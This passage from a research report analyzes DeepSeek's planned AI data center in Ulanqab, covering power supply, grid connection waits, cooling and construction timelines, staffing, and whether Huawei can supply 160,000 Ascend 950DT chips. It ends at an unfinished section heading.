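Different backup systems cover power gaps of different lengths. Batteries inside the data center take over instantly if the supply fails and usually last long enough for diesel generators to start. The generators can run for as long as they have fuel, but they are expensive to operate and are meant for emergencies. When the wind drops for a day or two, the site draws on the public grid.

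Ulanqab's large storage plants can deliver up to 3.2 GW and hold 11.1 million kWh, according to Lu. Together they could power a one-gigawatt campus for about 11 hours, which is long enough to shift solar power from the afternoon to the night but not to cover several calm, cloudy days. Running the campus for three days would take 72 million kWh of storage. At an assumed 500 yuan per kWh, the batteries would cost 36 billion yuan, considerably more than the building.

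Coal plants therefore remain important. Envision told Global Times that 67% of the area's electricity comes from wind and solar, but Lu's figures show that two-thirds is the renewable share of generating capacity. Renewable capacity was 20.3 GW at the end of 2025. The other roughly 10 GW is presumably mostly coal, and coal plants run for many more hours. If the renewable plants average 28% of their maximum output and the coal plants 55%, each group produces about half of the city's electricity. In a calm week, coal would produce far more than half.

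Some places openly advertise their reliance on coal. The vice mayor of Huainan, a coal city in eastern China, told state television that the city's coal plants back up the renewable supply for computing, according to Huanqiu's *“算电协同”从技术突破变成了国家战略* (2026). Inner Mongolia promotes its wind and solar power instead, but its data centers rely on coal in much the same way.

A data center could also use less power when the wind is weak, most obviously by postponing training runs that nobody is waiting for. Yet most AI clusters still run as inflexible loads, according to an interview in the China Securities Journal (2026), partly because the rules for paying operators to adjust their power use are incomplete. The cost of the chips is probably a bigger reason. A gigawatt of AI servers loses about 5.4 million yuan in value every hour, while the electricity to run it costs 350,000 yuan. Pausing the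 servers makes sense only if power becomes many times more expensive or the grid company insists.

AI data centers can also be hard for the grid to serve because their demand changes suddenly. During training, a site's demand can drop to a quarter of its normal level while the system prepares data, then jump back to full power, a Siemens manager told 第一财经. In northern Hebei, which borders Ulanqab, the grid company measured near-instant swings of up to 10 MW from a single gigawatt-class data center and warned that several sites together could produce swings of more than 100 MW. Batteries and other fast storage at the site can absorb much of this variation, and a grid company may require them before it agrees to connect the site.

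### Is power scarce?

SemiAnalysis and the Alibaba executive give opposite impressions of China's power supply. Everlyn and colleagues describe the country as "largely free of power constraints". They report that Chinese companies routinely deliver 100 MW data centers in under 12 months, and that the national grid companies plan to invest more than 5 trillion yuan from 2026 to 2030, 40% more than in the previous five years. The Alibaba executive says power delivery can take three to five years, while building the halls takes 100 days.

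Everlyn and colleagues are describing the whole country and implicitly comparing it with the United States, where developers often struggle to find enough electricity. China does have plenty of generation. Its wind farms used only 94.3% of their potential output in 2025, down from 95.9% the year before, according to Dagong Credit. Li (2026), in *1360号文与我国新能源消纳政策的系统性升级*, reports that the unused share rose above 5% again in parts of the west, and blames weak local networks and poor coordination, among other things. Wasted wind power is evidence for both views, because the energy exists but the grid can't always deliver it to customers.

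The executive's estimate of three to five years is how long one large project may wait for delivery, and it is much longer than the 12 to 24 months that other industry sources give. It is plausible for a gigawatt campus that needs new high-voltage lines and a major substation upstream, but would be unusually long for a 100 MW building near existing lines. The 100 days probably refer to assembling prefabricated halls on a prepared site, since other construction estimates range from four to nine months.

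The 5 trillion yuan is weak evidence for Ulanqab because "national grid companies" suggests State Grid and China Southern Power Grid, and neither runs the city's network. Inner Mongolia Power does, and it has its own budget. Projects in the area are better evidence. Envision got 120 MW running within a year, and Epoch AI expects VNET's campus to grow from 221 MW to 700 MW of IT power by the third quarter of 2027. Adding almost 500 MW in about a year would be hard to reconcile with a general wait of three to five years. But both companies started early, and the first projects in an area use up the grid's spare capacity.

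Later projects face much more competition for electricity. Ulanqab's running and planned data centers totaled about 12.5 GW in June 2026, according to 人民網, and by mid-October the city had signed agreements for more than 25 GW. At a PUE of 1.2 and 70% load, 25 GW of IT power would draw 21 GW on average. On the assumptions above, all the city's power plants produce about 11 GW on average, and they also supply smelters, homes and customers outside the city. The 6.6 GW of approved projects would draw about 5.5 GW, or half of that output. Ulanqab can probably supply the approved projects if its network grows quickly, but it would need many more power plants and lines to supply everything it has signed.

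Other cities in the region want power too. *Inner Mongolia signs $27bn of AI computing projects* (Stan, 2026) reports that companies signed 12 computing projects worth 186 billion yuan in Hohhot on 22 August, and that ByteDance's cloud business was involved. An unnamed power industry source told 第一财经 that companies used to build their data centers first and then look for electricity, but now ask how much renewable power a place can offer and how much load its grid can carry. SemiAnalysis has become more careful about the region. In November, Tan and colleagues promised a further report on what limits data centers in Inner Mongolia, listing power first.

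National statistics can make delays look worse than they are. Sean cites a CINNO Research count of AI computing projects in the third quarter of 2026. By value, only 13.6% had reached delivery or operation, and 71.6% were still in planning or preparation. Sean blames substations for the backlog. Some projects are surely waiting for power, but a wave of new announcements would produce similar percentages even if every project were connected on time.

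ByteDance mostly leaves grid connections to its landlords, who apply years ahead and can offer them to whichever tenant signs first. If it built in Zhongwei, it would have to deal with the grid company itself. DeepSeek reportedly wants part of its gigawatt running by the end of 2027 or early 2028, but there has been no report that it has applied for a connection. If it applied in August 2026, when it advertised for its data center team, a wait of 12 to 24 months would end between August 2027 and August 2028, and a wait of three to five years would end in 2029 at the earliest. To meet its target, DeepSeek probably needs either a small first phase close to existing power lines or space from a landlord that already has power.

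## Designing, building and running the site

Engineers do much of the design work on a data center before construction starts, because the power and cooling equipment largely determines the shape of the building. DeepSeek's August notice asked for people from eight fields. The company has not explained how it would divide the work, but industry practice suggests where it would need each of them.

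### Electrical design

Power travels from the site's substation around the campus at medium voltage, usually 10,000 volts in China. Transformers at each building lower the voltage to about 400 volts. Power supplies in the racks convert the power to direct current at around 50 volts, and small converters beside each chip reduce that to less than one volt.

Electrical engineers try to keep the voltage high for as much of this route as they can. At a lower voltage the same power needs more current, and the heat lost in a cable grows with the square of the current. A 100 kW rack draws 2,000 amps at 50 volts but only 125 amps at 800 volts. With a sixteenth of the current, the same cable would lose 1/256 as much energy, which is why 800-volt direct current systems like the one Envision has installed in Ulanqab are attractive.

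The design also has to allow for equipment failures. Racks usually get power by two separate routes, and either one must be able to carry the full load. If each route normally runs at 60% of its capacity and one fails, the load on the other rises to 120%, its breakers open, and the whole row shuts down.

Batteries and diesel generators supply power when the grid itself fails, and energy engineers work out how much of each to buy. A building with 40 MW of IT power and a PUE of 1.2 draws 48 MW, so ten minutes of battery power takes 8,000 kWh of storage. Generators normally start in well under a minute, and the extra time allows operators to retry any that fail at the first attempt. The building would need 24 generators of 2 MW each, plus spares, and running 24 at full power would burn roughly 12,000 liters of fuel an hour. Ordinary diesel thickens in the cold, so operators in Ulanqab need winter-grade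 fuel or heated tanks.

The largest data centers increasingly have much less backup power than their peak demand, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for studying data centers. A training run can restart from its last saved copy after a power cut, so the owner of a training site may accept the risk. DeepSeek reportedly wants to use its Huawei chips in Ulanqab for inference, where a power cut would interrupt service to paying customers. It would probably want full backup there unless it could quickly move those customers to another site.

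### Air and liquid cooling

In an air-cooled hall, fans blow cold air through the servers, and air conditioners or outside air remove the heat. A cubic meter of air absorbs about 1.2 kilojoules for each degree it warms. If the air warms by 10°C, a 12 kW cabinet like those planned at Datong needs 12 ÷ (1.2 × 10) = 1 cubic meter of air per second, which ordinary fans can supply.

Cooling a 100 kW rack with air that warms by 10°C would take 8.3 cubic meters of air a second. The air would flow through the front of the rack at about 25 km/h, and the fans would use an impractical amount of power. Fans in Ulanqab have to move an even greater volume because the city lies at around 1,400 meters, where the air is about 15% thinner than at sea level. Water warming by the same 10°C could carry off the heat at 2.4 liters a second.

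Spreading the chips over more racks would make them easier to cool but harder to connect, because the fastest links between them often use copper cables that work over only a few meters. Builders therefore pack the chips tightly and cool them with liquid.

In the most common kind of liquid cooling, coolant runs through metal plates on top of the chips, and a heat exchanger transfers the heat to a second loop that leads outdoors. The coolant can often keep the chips cool enough even when it enters at 40°C. In a place as cold as Ulanqab, outdoor air could cool the second loop almost all year without compressors. Power supplies and other small parts usually still need some air cooling.

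Some new sites in Ulanqab seem to fall between these extremes. *乌兰察布72小时，目睹AI时代的工业奇观* (刘 and 李, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet LatePost, describes a 13-hectare campus with more than 5,000 racks, nearly 1,000 air conditioners and over 2,000 tonnes of copper for cooling. The investment was more than 3 billion yuan. At the usual 20 million yuan per megawatt, that would buy about 150 MW, or 30 kW per rack. Each air conditioner would then remove around 150 kW of heat, which is reasonable for a large unit. If so, the racks are dense by older standards but are still cooled mostly by air.

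Heating and ventilation engineers have to prevent hot spots in air-cooled halls, and leaks and blockages in liquid-cooled ones. They also have less time to react when liquid cooling fails. If the pumps stop, the small amount of coolant in the cold plates heats up within seconds, and the chips must slow down or switch off. The pumps therefore need battery power, as the servers do.

Environmental engineers deal with generator exhaust, used cooling water and noise. 刘 and 李 compared the rooftop fans at one of Ulanqab's older data centers to a helicopter taking off. A design that exceeds the limits on any of these can delay environmental approval or force the owner to replace equipment after opening.

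### From ground works to handover

Civil engineers test the soil, level the site, lay drains and cable ducts, and design the foundations. The ground in Ulanqab freezes well over a meter deep in winter, and wet soil expands as it freezes, so a shallow foundation can lift and crack. A dense AI rack can weigh more than a tonne, and some of the city's new data centers have four floors. The upper floors must support the racks the owner will want in five years, which may be heavier than today's.

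China Unicom planned to complete the four-story frame of its first Ulanqab building by 15 December 2026, only 80 days after breaking ground, according to 内蒙古日报. Concrete that freezes before it hardens stays weak, so the builders planned to cover the work with heated tents. Summer and autumn are the main building season in the city, and contractors try to save indoor jobs for the cold months.

Electrical crews then install the transformers, switchgear and batteries while others fit the pipes, pumps and chillers. Hu Xingzan, the technology chief of Envision's AI data center business, said customers used to accept 12 months for construction, then nine, then six, and some now ask for two or three. To keep up, builders have begun to secure land, put up halls and order large equipment in advance, 金融界 reports.

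One project manager in Ulanqab described a contract with a penalty of 500,000 yuan for each day of delay. That is a lot for a builder but much less than the tenant loses. In Epoch AI's cost model, servers and networks cost $26 billion per gigawatt. At that price, the equipment for a 30 MW building would cost about 5.3 billion yuan and lose 2.9 million yuan of its value every day over a five-year life. The penalty would cover about a sixth of that loss.

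Communications engineers design and test the network. The campus that 刘 and 李 describe has more than 1,000 km of optical fiber, and a speck of dust on one connector can slow a link enough to delay a training run. Outside the building, a classic mistake is to lay the main and backup cables in the same trench, where one excavator can cut both.

Testing begins before the equipment reaches the site. An advertisement on the job board SimplyHired for a data center testing engineer lists factory tests, on-site work and final acceptance. In the last stage, crews typically fill the hall with electric heaters that imitate servers and run it at full power. They then cut the grid supply to see whether the batteries, generators and pumps respond in the right order.

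Automation engineers matter most at this point because the building can fail even if every machine passes its own test. After a power cut, for example, the control software might restart the servers before the cooling. ByteDance's June call for testing firms included tests of the systems working together.

At handover, the owner receives the building along with drawings, test records, spare parts and training. In China, the developer also files a record of the final inspection with the local government. The servers may still have to be installed after that. When a local government announced such a filing for a building at another campus in September 2026, Epoch AI allowed three more months before counting the building as operational.

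### Building from factory-made parts

The fastest builders do much of this work in factories. Workers there mount transformers, switchgear and batteries on a steel frame, or join pumps and pipes into a single unit, and test each unit before shipping it to the site. Meanwhile, other crews prepare the ground. The method is well established in China. Tencent deployed its third-generation modular design in 2014, according to Everlyn and colleagues.

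Alibaba Cloud builds this way in Ulanqab, with factories supplying large parts of its data centers for assembly on site. The company says it aims to finish construction in 100 days and that the practical limit is about four and a half months. These figures are believable because 刘 and 李 report that other contractors in the city have to finish a building every three months.

But factory-made designs are hard to change. Once a factory has started on a hundred identical cooling units, fitting a wider pipe or a larger pump means reworking all of them. A company that orders modules for 30 kW racks and then buys chips that need 100 kW per rack may have to leave most of the floor empty or rebuild the hall.

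DeepSeek's June post listed modular construction among the technologies its new planning engineer would study, according to 量子位. To get the full benefit of modular construction, DeepSeek would have to choose its chips before ordering the building. The reported Huawei order may therefore help it plan power and cooling, even if the chips arrive much later.

### VNET's campus from above

Satellite images give the best public record of how long a large campus takes to build in Ulanqab. Epoch AI used them to reconstruct the history of VNET's Bayin campus:

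- March 2024: Crews began clearing land for the first buildings, and VNET announced its agreement with the city.
- February 2025: Five buildings were under construction. They had their chillers, the machines that make cold water, but no finished roofs.
- July 2025: Building 1 opened with 38 MW of IT power.
- November 2025: Buildings 2 and 5 brought the total to 171 MW.
- December 2025: Building 4 brought it to 221 MW.
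- May 2026: Building 9 had all its chillers and lacked only its roof. At the pace of the earlier buildings, it would open by the end of the year.

Epoch AI estimated the opening dates by inferring from the images when each building was structurally complete and adding three months for fitting it out, so any of these dates could be wrong by a month or more. Images sometimes give more direct evidence that a site is running. Those of another campus showed colored smears on the cooling tower fans, a sign that the blades were turning.

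Chillers also help in estimating how much power a building can use. From above, most look like rectangular boxes with fans on top, and the number of fans on a chiller is a good guide to how much heat it can remove. Epoch AI multiplies that capacity by the number of chillers, then divides by an allowance for heat from sources other than the computers. If a building had 50 chillers that could each remove 1.2 MW of heat, and the allowance were 1.1, its IT power would be 50 × 1.2 ÷ 1.1, or about 55 MW.

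This works well when analysts identify the equipment correctly. For a Google data center in Omaha, the method's estimate almost exactly matched the cooling capacity in a permit. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI at first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW for a single building, which was clearly too high. It now expects about 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For VNET's 221 MW, that means a range of about 158 to 309 MW.

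Outsiders can't easily repeat the work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI publishes its method but doesn't explain in detail how to read the images. SemiAnalysis sells its satellite-based model to companies. The Bayin history depends on only four high-resolution images, the latest from May 2026.

The 700 MW forecast is less certain than the history. Epoch AI dates it to the third quarter of 2027 in its summary, but in its notes it expects the nine-building section to be fully running only by late 2027 or early 2028. The four buildings already open average 55 MW, so the other five would have to average 96 MW to reach 700 MW. Those five may be larger, or the total may include two further buildings that Epoch AI expects later.

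Epoch AI's estimate of the campus's total cost is probably too high, unless the chips cost more than it assumes. Its standard rate includes $12 billion per gigawatt for construction, land and utilities, which is three to four times what Chinese builders report.

Satellite images are least useful for identifying who uses a data center. Epoch AI lists ByteDance as both the user of the campus and the owner of its chips, but marks both as speculative. ByteDance reportedly ordered about 500 MW from VNET in early 2026, but that doesn't settle who uses the first four buildings, which were already running by then. The order would be better evidence of who will use the buildings still under construction.

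### Can DeepSeek open in time?

凤凰网科技 relayed reports that DeepSeek aims for partial operation by the end of 2027 or early 2028. The pace of other projects in Ulanqab shows when work would have to start to meet that target. The table adds three months for installing servers to Alibaba Cloud's construction limit of four and a half months.

| Pace | Months from starting work on site to running | Latest start for the end of December 2027 | Latest start for the end of March 2028 |
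|---|---|---|---|
| VNET's western buildings | About 24 | December 2025 | March 2026 |
| VNET's first building | 15 | September 2026 | December 2026 |
| Envision's first phase | 12 | December 2026 | March 2027 |
| Alibaba Cloud's limit, plus servers | 7.5 | Mid-May 2027 | Mid-August 2027 |
| Finished hall from a landlord | 3 | September 2027 | December 2027 |

The figure for Envision may be too short. Workers were reportedly still finishing and testing its first phase three months after the official opening, which would bring the total to about 15 months, the same as VNET's first building. VNET's western buildings probably took longer for reasons specific to VNET, such as waiting for tenants, so they are a weak guide to how fast a company in a hurry could build.

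American projects are often slower. Building OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, takes around two years and a few thousand workers, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that the time from construction to operation ranged from just over a year to about 3.6 years across all the sites Epoch AI was tracking at the start of 2026.

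No one had reported DeepSeek breaking ground by early December 2026, though it could have done so unnoticed under a landlord's name. If it hasn't started, waiting until April 2027 would make more sense, because winter will make ground works slow and expensive. A first building started then would open in about November 2027 at Alibaba Cloud's pace, April 2028 at Envision's or July 2028 at the pace of VNET's first building.

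Preparation could push these dates back. China Unicom's project took most of 2026 to go from agreement to groundbreaking. If DeepSeek reached an agreement in December 2026 and needed eight months to prepare, it would break ground in August 2027. Even if it then built as fast as Alibaba Cloud, the site would only just open by the end of March 2028. A new grid connection could take longer.

DeepSeek is therefore unlikely to have its own building running by the end of 2027 unless it is much further along than any public evidence suggests. It could have a small first phase, made from standard modules, running in early 2028. It can comfortably meet the target only if rented space counts, because it could take over a finished hall as late as autumn 2027 and still be on time. 量子位 estimates that a full gigawatt takes one to two years to build and equip, but five to eight years including the grid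 connection and supply chain. The longer estimate looks too pessimistic for Ulanqab, but a complete DeepSeek campus before 2029 would be surprising.

### Running the site

Thousands of people work on a new data center during the busiest three or four months, but one park manager told 刘 and 李 that a finished building needs fewer than 20 for monitoring and maintenance. 凤凰网科技, drawing on the same reporting, lists eight duty staff, two electricians, two cooling technicians and one person for the low-voltage systems, such as alarms and sensors. If the eight duty staff work in four shifts, only two are there at night.

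The same article gives a rule of about one person per megawatt, which fits a building of under 20 MW but not the larger ones. By that rule, VNET's four open buildings would need 55 people each. A gigawatt campus with buildings of that size would need about 1,000 people by the same rule, but at most about 360 at 20 per building. The lower figure is more believable because the whole city reportedly needs no more than 500 such workers.

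Technicians should be easy to find because at least 15 schools in the area train them. One school advertises a 19,800-yuan course with a guaranteed job. Half of the roughly 120 graduates that one training center tracked earned 5,000 to 5,500 yuan a month. DeepSeek's April job posts offered two to six times as much, which suggests it wanted people who could manage contractors and design procedures as well as watch the equipment.

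Much of the daily work is routine. China Mobile International's job advertisement *Assistant Electrical Engineer, Data Centre* lists inspections, emergency drills and help with writing operating and emergency procedures. Technicians also test generators, replace batteries and change air filters. Maintenance can cause outages. A technician has to switch off one of a rack's two power routes to service it, and opening the wrong breaker during that time cuts all power to the rack. Written steps and a second person to check them prevent many of these accidents.

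Even an experienced operator with backup chillers can lose cooling. In December 2022 a cooling failure disrupted part of Alibaba Cloud's Hong Kong region for much of a day. Alibaba said air had entered the water system and stopped the chillers. The backup chillers didn't help because they used the same water loop, and the rising heat set off the sprinklers in one room.

DeepSeek would need staff to find and replace broken parts around the clock if it ran the 160,000 Huawei chips it reportedly wants. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips in 2024, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours, mostly because of hardware. At the same rate per chip, 160,000 chips would have a fault about every 19 minutes, though Huawei's chips may be more or less reliable than Nvidia's.

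In training, one failed chip can stop thousands of others until the run restarts from a saved copy. In inference, software can send requests to other servers while someone repairs the failed one. Failures are therefore easier to handle if a new site starts with inference, as long as it has enough spare servers. Computer science, the last field listed in DeepSeek's notice, covers the software that detects faults and moves the work.

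DeepSeek already has experience running a computing cluster. The engineers who built Fire-Flyer 2 for its parent company reported saving training progress every five minutes and checking hardware every week. According to 人民網, the August notice also describes the building and the computers as one system, in which power, cooling and scheduling all affect the computing delivered. A company that designs its own models could, for example, slow its least urgent work for an hour when a chiller fails, instead of shutting down a hall.

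DeepSeek has no track record with high-voltage equipment, foundations or large cooling plants, but it can buy most of that expertise from design institutes, contractors and firms that run data centers for others. ByteDance has less to learn, because it has looked after servers in rented halls for years and has built at least one large data center itself, in Huailai. Even a company that hires contractors for everything needs its own people to set the requirements and witness the final tests, since a builder that loses 500,000 yuan for every day of delay has a strong reason to call a hall finished before it is ready.

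## Filling the buildings with AI chips

A Chinese company can't order as many AI chips as it can afford. On 4 September 2026 Bloomberg reported, from unnamed sources, that DeepSeek wanted at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips for its campus in Inner Mongolia. *DeepSeek планує велике замовлення на чіпи штучного інтелекту від Huawei* (Сизов, 2026) translates most of the article into Ukrainian. DeepSeek planned to use the chips only for inference for now. It wanted more chips, but Huawei had no spare capacity. Outlook Business reports that a shortage of parts such as advanced memory would limit 950DT output to the "low hundreds of thousands" in 2026. Huawei also had other customers to supply and wanted to export a few chips, so DeepSeek's order could take more than a year to fill.

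The cluster would be larger than any other publicly known cluster of Huawei AI chips. But one person familiar with Huawei's production expected China to have several of that size by the time DeepSeek's opens. DeepSeek did not respond to Bloomberg, and Huawei had no immediate comment.

### The Ascend 950DT

A language model answers a question in two stages. It first processes the whole prompt (prefill), which takes a lot of calculation. Then it writes the answer one token at a time (decode), and the chips have to read the model's parameters from memory again for every token. Huawei makes a version of the Ascend 950 for each stage. The 950PR is meant for prefill and has cheaper, slower memory, while the 950DT has fast memory for decode and training.

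Huawei executive Eric Xu announced the 950DT's specifications in *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (2025), a year before the chip went on sale. The products are somewhat weaker than announced. The table compares the announced specifications with Huawei's listings for a liquid-cooled cabinet of 64 chips and an air-cooled server with eight. FP8 and FP4 are 8-bit and 4-bit number formats that AI models use to save time and memory.

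| Per chip | Announced in 2025 | Liquid-cooled cabinet | Air-cooled server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 144 GB | 96 GB | 96 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 4 TB/s | 4 TB/s | 4 TB/s |
| Computing power, FP8 | 1 petaflop | 0.92 petaflops | 0.80 petaflops |
| Computing power, FP4 | 2 petaflops | 1.78 petaflops | 1.56 petaflops |
| Power, with the chip's share of the server | Not given | About 1.56 kW | Up to 1.81 kW |

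The reduction in memory matters more than the reduction in speed because memory holds both the model and the conversations in progress. A chip with a third less memory can serve fewer users at once. A 144 GB version may still follow, and CBINEWS's *DeepSeek数据中心被曝将采购16万颗昇腾950DT芯片* (2026) gives 144 GB as the memory of the chips DeepSeek would buy. In an analysis of Huawei's chip production, Epoch AI assumes that the chips shipping in 2026 have 96 GB.

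Huawei has started delivering the chip, so far in clusters of about a thousand. In September, Huawei and China Telecom opened a liquid-cooled cluster in Shanghai with room for 1,024 chips, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026). In November, Huawei and several partners opened a 1-billion-yuan cluster in the southern port of Shantou in response to requests from users abroad. Huawei's cloud business began renting out Ascend 950 computing in China on 30 September and overseas on 30 November, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026).

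In September Huawei announced more than 1,000 deployments of its "supernodes" or SuperPoDs, groups of chips with links fast enough to work as one computer. 华尔街见闻 took these to be Ascend 950 systems, which would mean much wider use of that chip, but this is probably a mistake. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) attributes them to the older 910C chip. TechNode's version is more believable because Eric Xu had already counted over 300 of the older systems a year before, and 1,000 new ones with 1,024 chips each would have needed about a million 950DTs.

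### How much of a gigawatt the chips would fill

The largest Ascend 950 system that Huawei has announced, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, has 8,192 chips. DeepSeek's order of 160,000 chips would be enough for about 20 of these. According to Eric Xu, each has 128 cabinets for computing and 32 for communications, and takes up 1,000 square meters. Twenty would need about 2 hectares of floor. The floor would also have to be strong, because a computing cabinet weighs 1.7 tonnes and stands on 0.84 square meters.

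However, Huawei's product page lists 1,024 chips as the maximum. The company displayed a machine of that size in July and had planned to release the full version by the end of the year. If DeepSeek gets the smaller systems, it will need about 157 of them.

Either way, 160,000 chips at 64 per cabinet fill 2,500 cabinets. At 100 kW each, these draw 250 MW, including the ordinary processors in each cabinet but not the separate communications cabinets or storage. The estimate adds an assumed 15% for those, equivalent to about 60 kW per communications cabinet. The last column of the table applies a PUE of 1.2, the limit for new data centers in the national hubs.

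| Type of server | Chips and servers | With network and storage | With cooling and losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid-cooled cabinets | 250 MW | 288 MW | 345 MW |
| Air-cooled servers | 290 MW | 334 MW | 400 MW |

The order would therefore fill 29% to 33% of DeepSeek's planned gigawatt if that figure is IT power, and 35% to 40% if it is total power. These percentages are based on close to maximum loads, and average consumption would be lower. The allowance for the network is uncertain, but it seems about right given Huawei's next system, in which new optical parts save more than 550 kW across 4,096 chips, or 134 watts per chip. The saving alone equals 9% of what a 950DT cabinet draws per chip.

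At about 1.8 kW per chip, including the network, DeepSeek would need roughly 560,000 of these chips to fill a gigawatt of IT power.

The cost is less certain. 快科技 puts the order at 40 billion yuan, or 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) per chip. Epoch AI found no authoritative price but considers $20,000 reasonable, which would lower the order to about 22 billion yuan. At these prices, the chips to fill the whole gigawatt would cost between 75 and 140 billion yuan. Even with the rest of the servers added, the total may be well below the 238 billion yuan implied by Epoch AI's general rate for AI data centers, though DeepSeek's gigawatt would also provide less computing power.

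### What they would be worth in H100s

Outsiders use Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022, as a yardstick for AI chips. Epoch AI puts the 950DT at about half an H100, based on the chip's announced 1 petaflop in FP8. By that estimate, DeepSeek's 160,000 chips would equal 80,000 H100s. The figures for the actual products give a total of about 74,000 with liquid-cooled cabinets and 64,000 with air-cooled servers.

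By this measure, DeepSeek would have much less computing power than VNET's campus in the same city, which Epoch AI estimates at 123,000 H100-equivalents on 221 MW. The Huawei chips would provide about half as much computing power per megawatt as the chips at VNET's campus. This comparison is rough because Epoch AI had to guess which chips VNET's tenant uses.

Huawei's less mature software probably leaves more of each chip's capacity unused, which would lower the total. But arithmetic speed is a poor measure for decode, the stage when a model writes its answer, because the chips spend much of that time waiting for data from memory. The 950DT's memory bandwidth is comparable to the H100's, so for decode, 160,000 of them could come closer to 160,000 H100s. On paper, the total is 65,000 to 80,000 H100-equivalents, with the chips performing relatively better when writing answers and worse when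 training models.

### How many chips Huawei can make

The supply of fast memory limits Huawei's production. The 950DT uses high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory chips. US export controls have restricted HBM sales to China since December 2024. Chinese companies had stockpiled more than 10 million stacks before then, and Epoch AI expects these to run out in 2026.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026:

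- 750,000 of the 950PR, which doesn't need HBM.
- 430,000 of the older 910C, with stockpiled and smuggled memory.
- 320,000 of the 950DT, three-quarters of them with Chinese memory and the rest with smuggled memory.

The last figure agrees with the output Bloomberg's source described. DeepSeek's order would take half of that year's production, and filling a full gigawatt would take about 1.7 times as much as Huawei makes in the year. Huawei is unlikely to supply one customer with that much when Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are also buying.

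Supply should improve in 2027. Epoch AI uses a SemiAnalysis forecast that CXMT, China's main memory maker, will raise its HBM production from 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 55,000 a month at the end of 2027. If Huawei's 950DT output grew in proportion, DeepSeek could get its whole order within a year by taking slightly more than a quarter of that output. But Huawei's share of the HBM may shrink because other Chinese chip designers also want it.

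A better chip won't solve the memory shortage. Huawei now plans to release the 960DT in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters early. According to the plans Eric Xu announced, it will have twice the computing power of the 950DT and 288 GB of memory. That is twice the memory originally planned for the 950DT, and three times the 96 GB in the version Huawei sells today. Unless Huawei cuts the memory again, each 960DT will use as much memory as three current 950DTs but provide the computing power of only two. As long as memory is the bottleneck, switching to the 960DT would therefore reduce the total computing power Huawei can supply, though it would save space and cabling.

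### Why run models on Huawei chips but train them on Nvidia's

According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Part of the difficulty was software. AI developers have spent years finding and fixing problems in CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and far less time doing so in CANN, Huawei's equivalent.

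Inference needs less from the software than training does, because the company runs the same finished model millions of times and engineers can tune the code for it. Before releasing V4, its 2026 model, DeepSeek spent months rewriting parts of it with Huawei and another Chinese chip designer, according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek V4 model will run on Huawei chips* (2026), which cites The Information. Researchers preparing a training run change the model constantly, and each change may expose a new fault.

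The links between chips matter for a similar reason. In an Nvidia rack, all 72 chips can exchange data at full speed at the same time. Huawei connects far more chips, but in layers: 64 in a cabinet, 16 cabinets in a group of 1,024, and eight groups in the full SuperPoD. Data traveling between distant chips shares the connections between layers, which can become congested. A large training run sends data across the whole cluster at every step, so the slowest connection can delay the whole run.

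A copy of a model that only answers questions can fit in one cabinet. DeepSeek's V3 model from 2024 has 671 billion parameters, which take up 671 GB at one byte each. A cabinet of 64 chips has 6,144 GB of memory, enough for the model and many conversations. DeepSeek could run thousands of separate copies on its 160,000 chips and rarely need the long-distance links.

Frequent breakdowns are another obstacle to training on so many chips, though an inference cluster can work around them. Huawei advertises that its Ascend 950 cloud can keep a training job going for 40 days and recover from a failure within 10 minutes. At the failure rate Meta recorded, 10-minute stops would waste around 5% of the time on a cluster of 16,000 chips and about a third on a cluster of 160,000.

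Huawei's prices also suit inference better than training. Epoch AI estimates that, per dollar, Nvidia's B300 has 3.4 times the arithmetic speed of the 950DT but the same memory bandwidth, assuming the Huawei chip costs $20,000. At the higher price reported in the Chinese press, the B300 would offer more of both per dollar.

In an interview for *ByteDance Is in Talks to Buy Iluvatar AI Chips, Sources Say* (Lv and Chen, 2026), Li Yuxuan, who heads AI infrastructure technology at the Chinese developer ModelBest, also argues that inference demands less of links and software. He says the same of memory bandwidth, which is doubtful for large models because decode depends heavily on it.

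Training on Chinese chips is still possible. The delivery company Meituan announced in June that it had trained a model on 50,000 of them, Outlook Business reports. If DeepSeek's engineers gain experience running V4 on Huawei chips, they may try training on them again, and the 950DT would be suitable for that.

For now, DeepSeek needs Nvidia chips. Trump administration officials have accused it of obtaining Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips and installing them in Inner Mongolia, according to The News International's *DeepSeek plans massive Huawei chip order for Mongolia data center* (2026). Bloomberg has not verified the accusation. If it is true, DeepSeek already has training equipment in the region, and the Huawei chips would complement it.

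### What DeepSeek has said about V4

According to CBINEWS, DeepSeek said a shortage of high-end computing was limiting how much work its V4-Pro service could handle. The company said it expected to cut the service's price substantially once Huawei's Ascend 950 supernodes became available in volume.

This supports Bloomberg's account of the shortage, and it comes from DeepSeek itself, unlike the reported order. Although a shortage is a convenient explanation for a high price, DeepSeek had little reason to promise a cut unless it expected the chips, since customers might put off buying. DeepSeek could keep the promise without the Inner Mongolia campus, because Huawei supernodes in a rented hall or another company's cloud would also add capacity.

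### ByteDance's several suppliers

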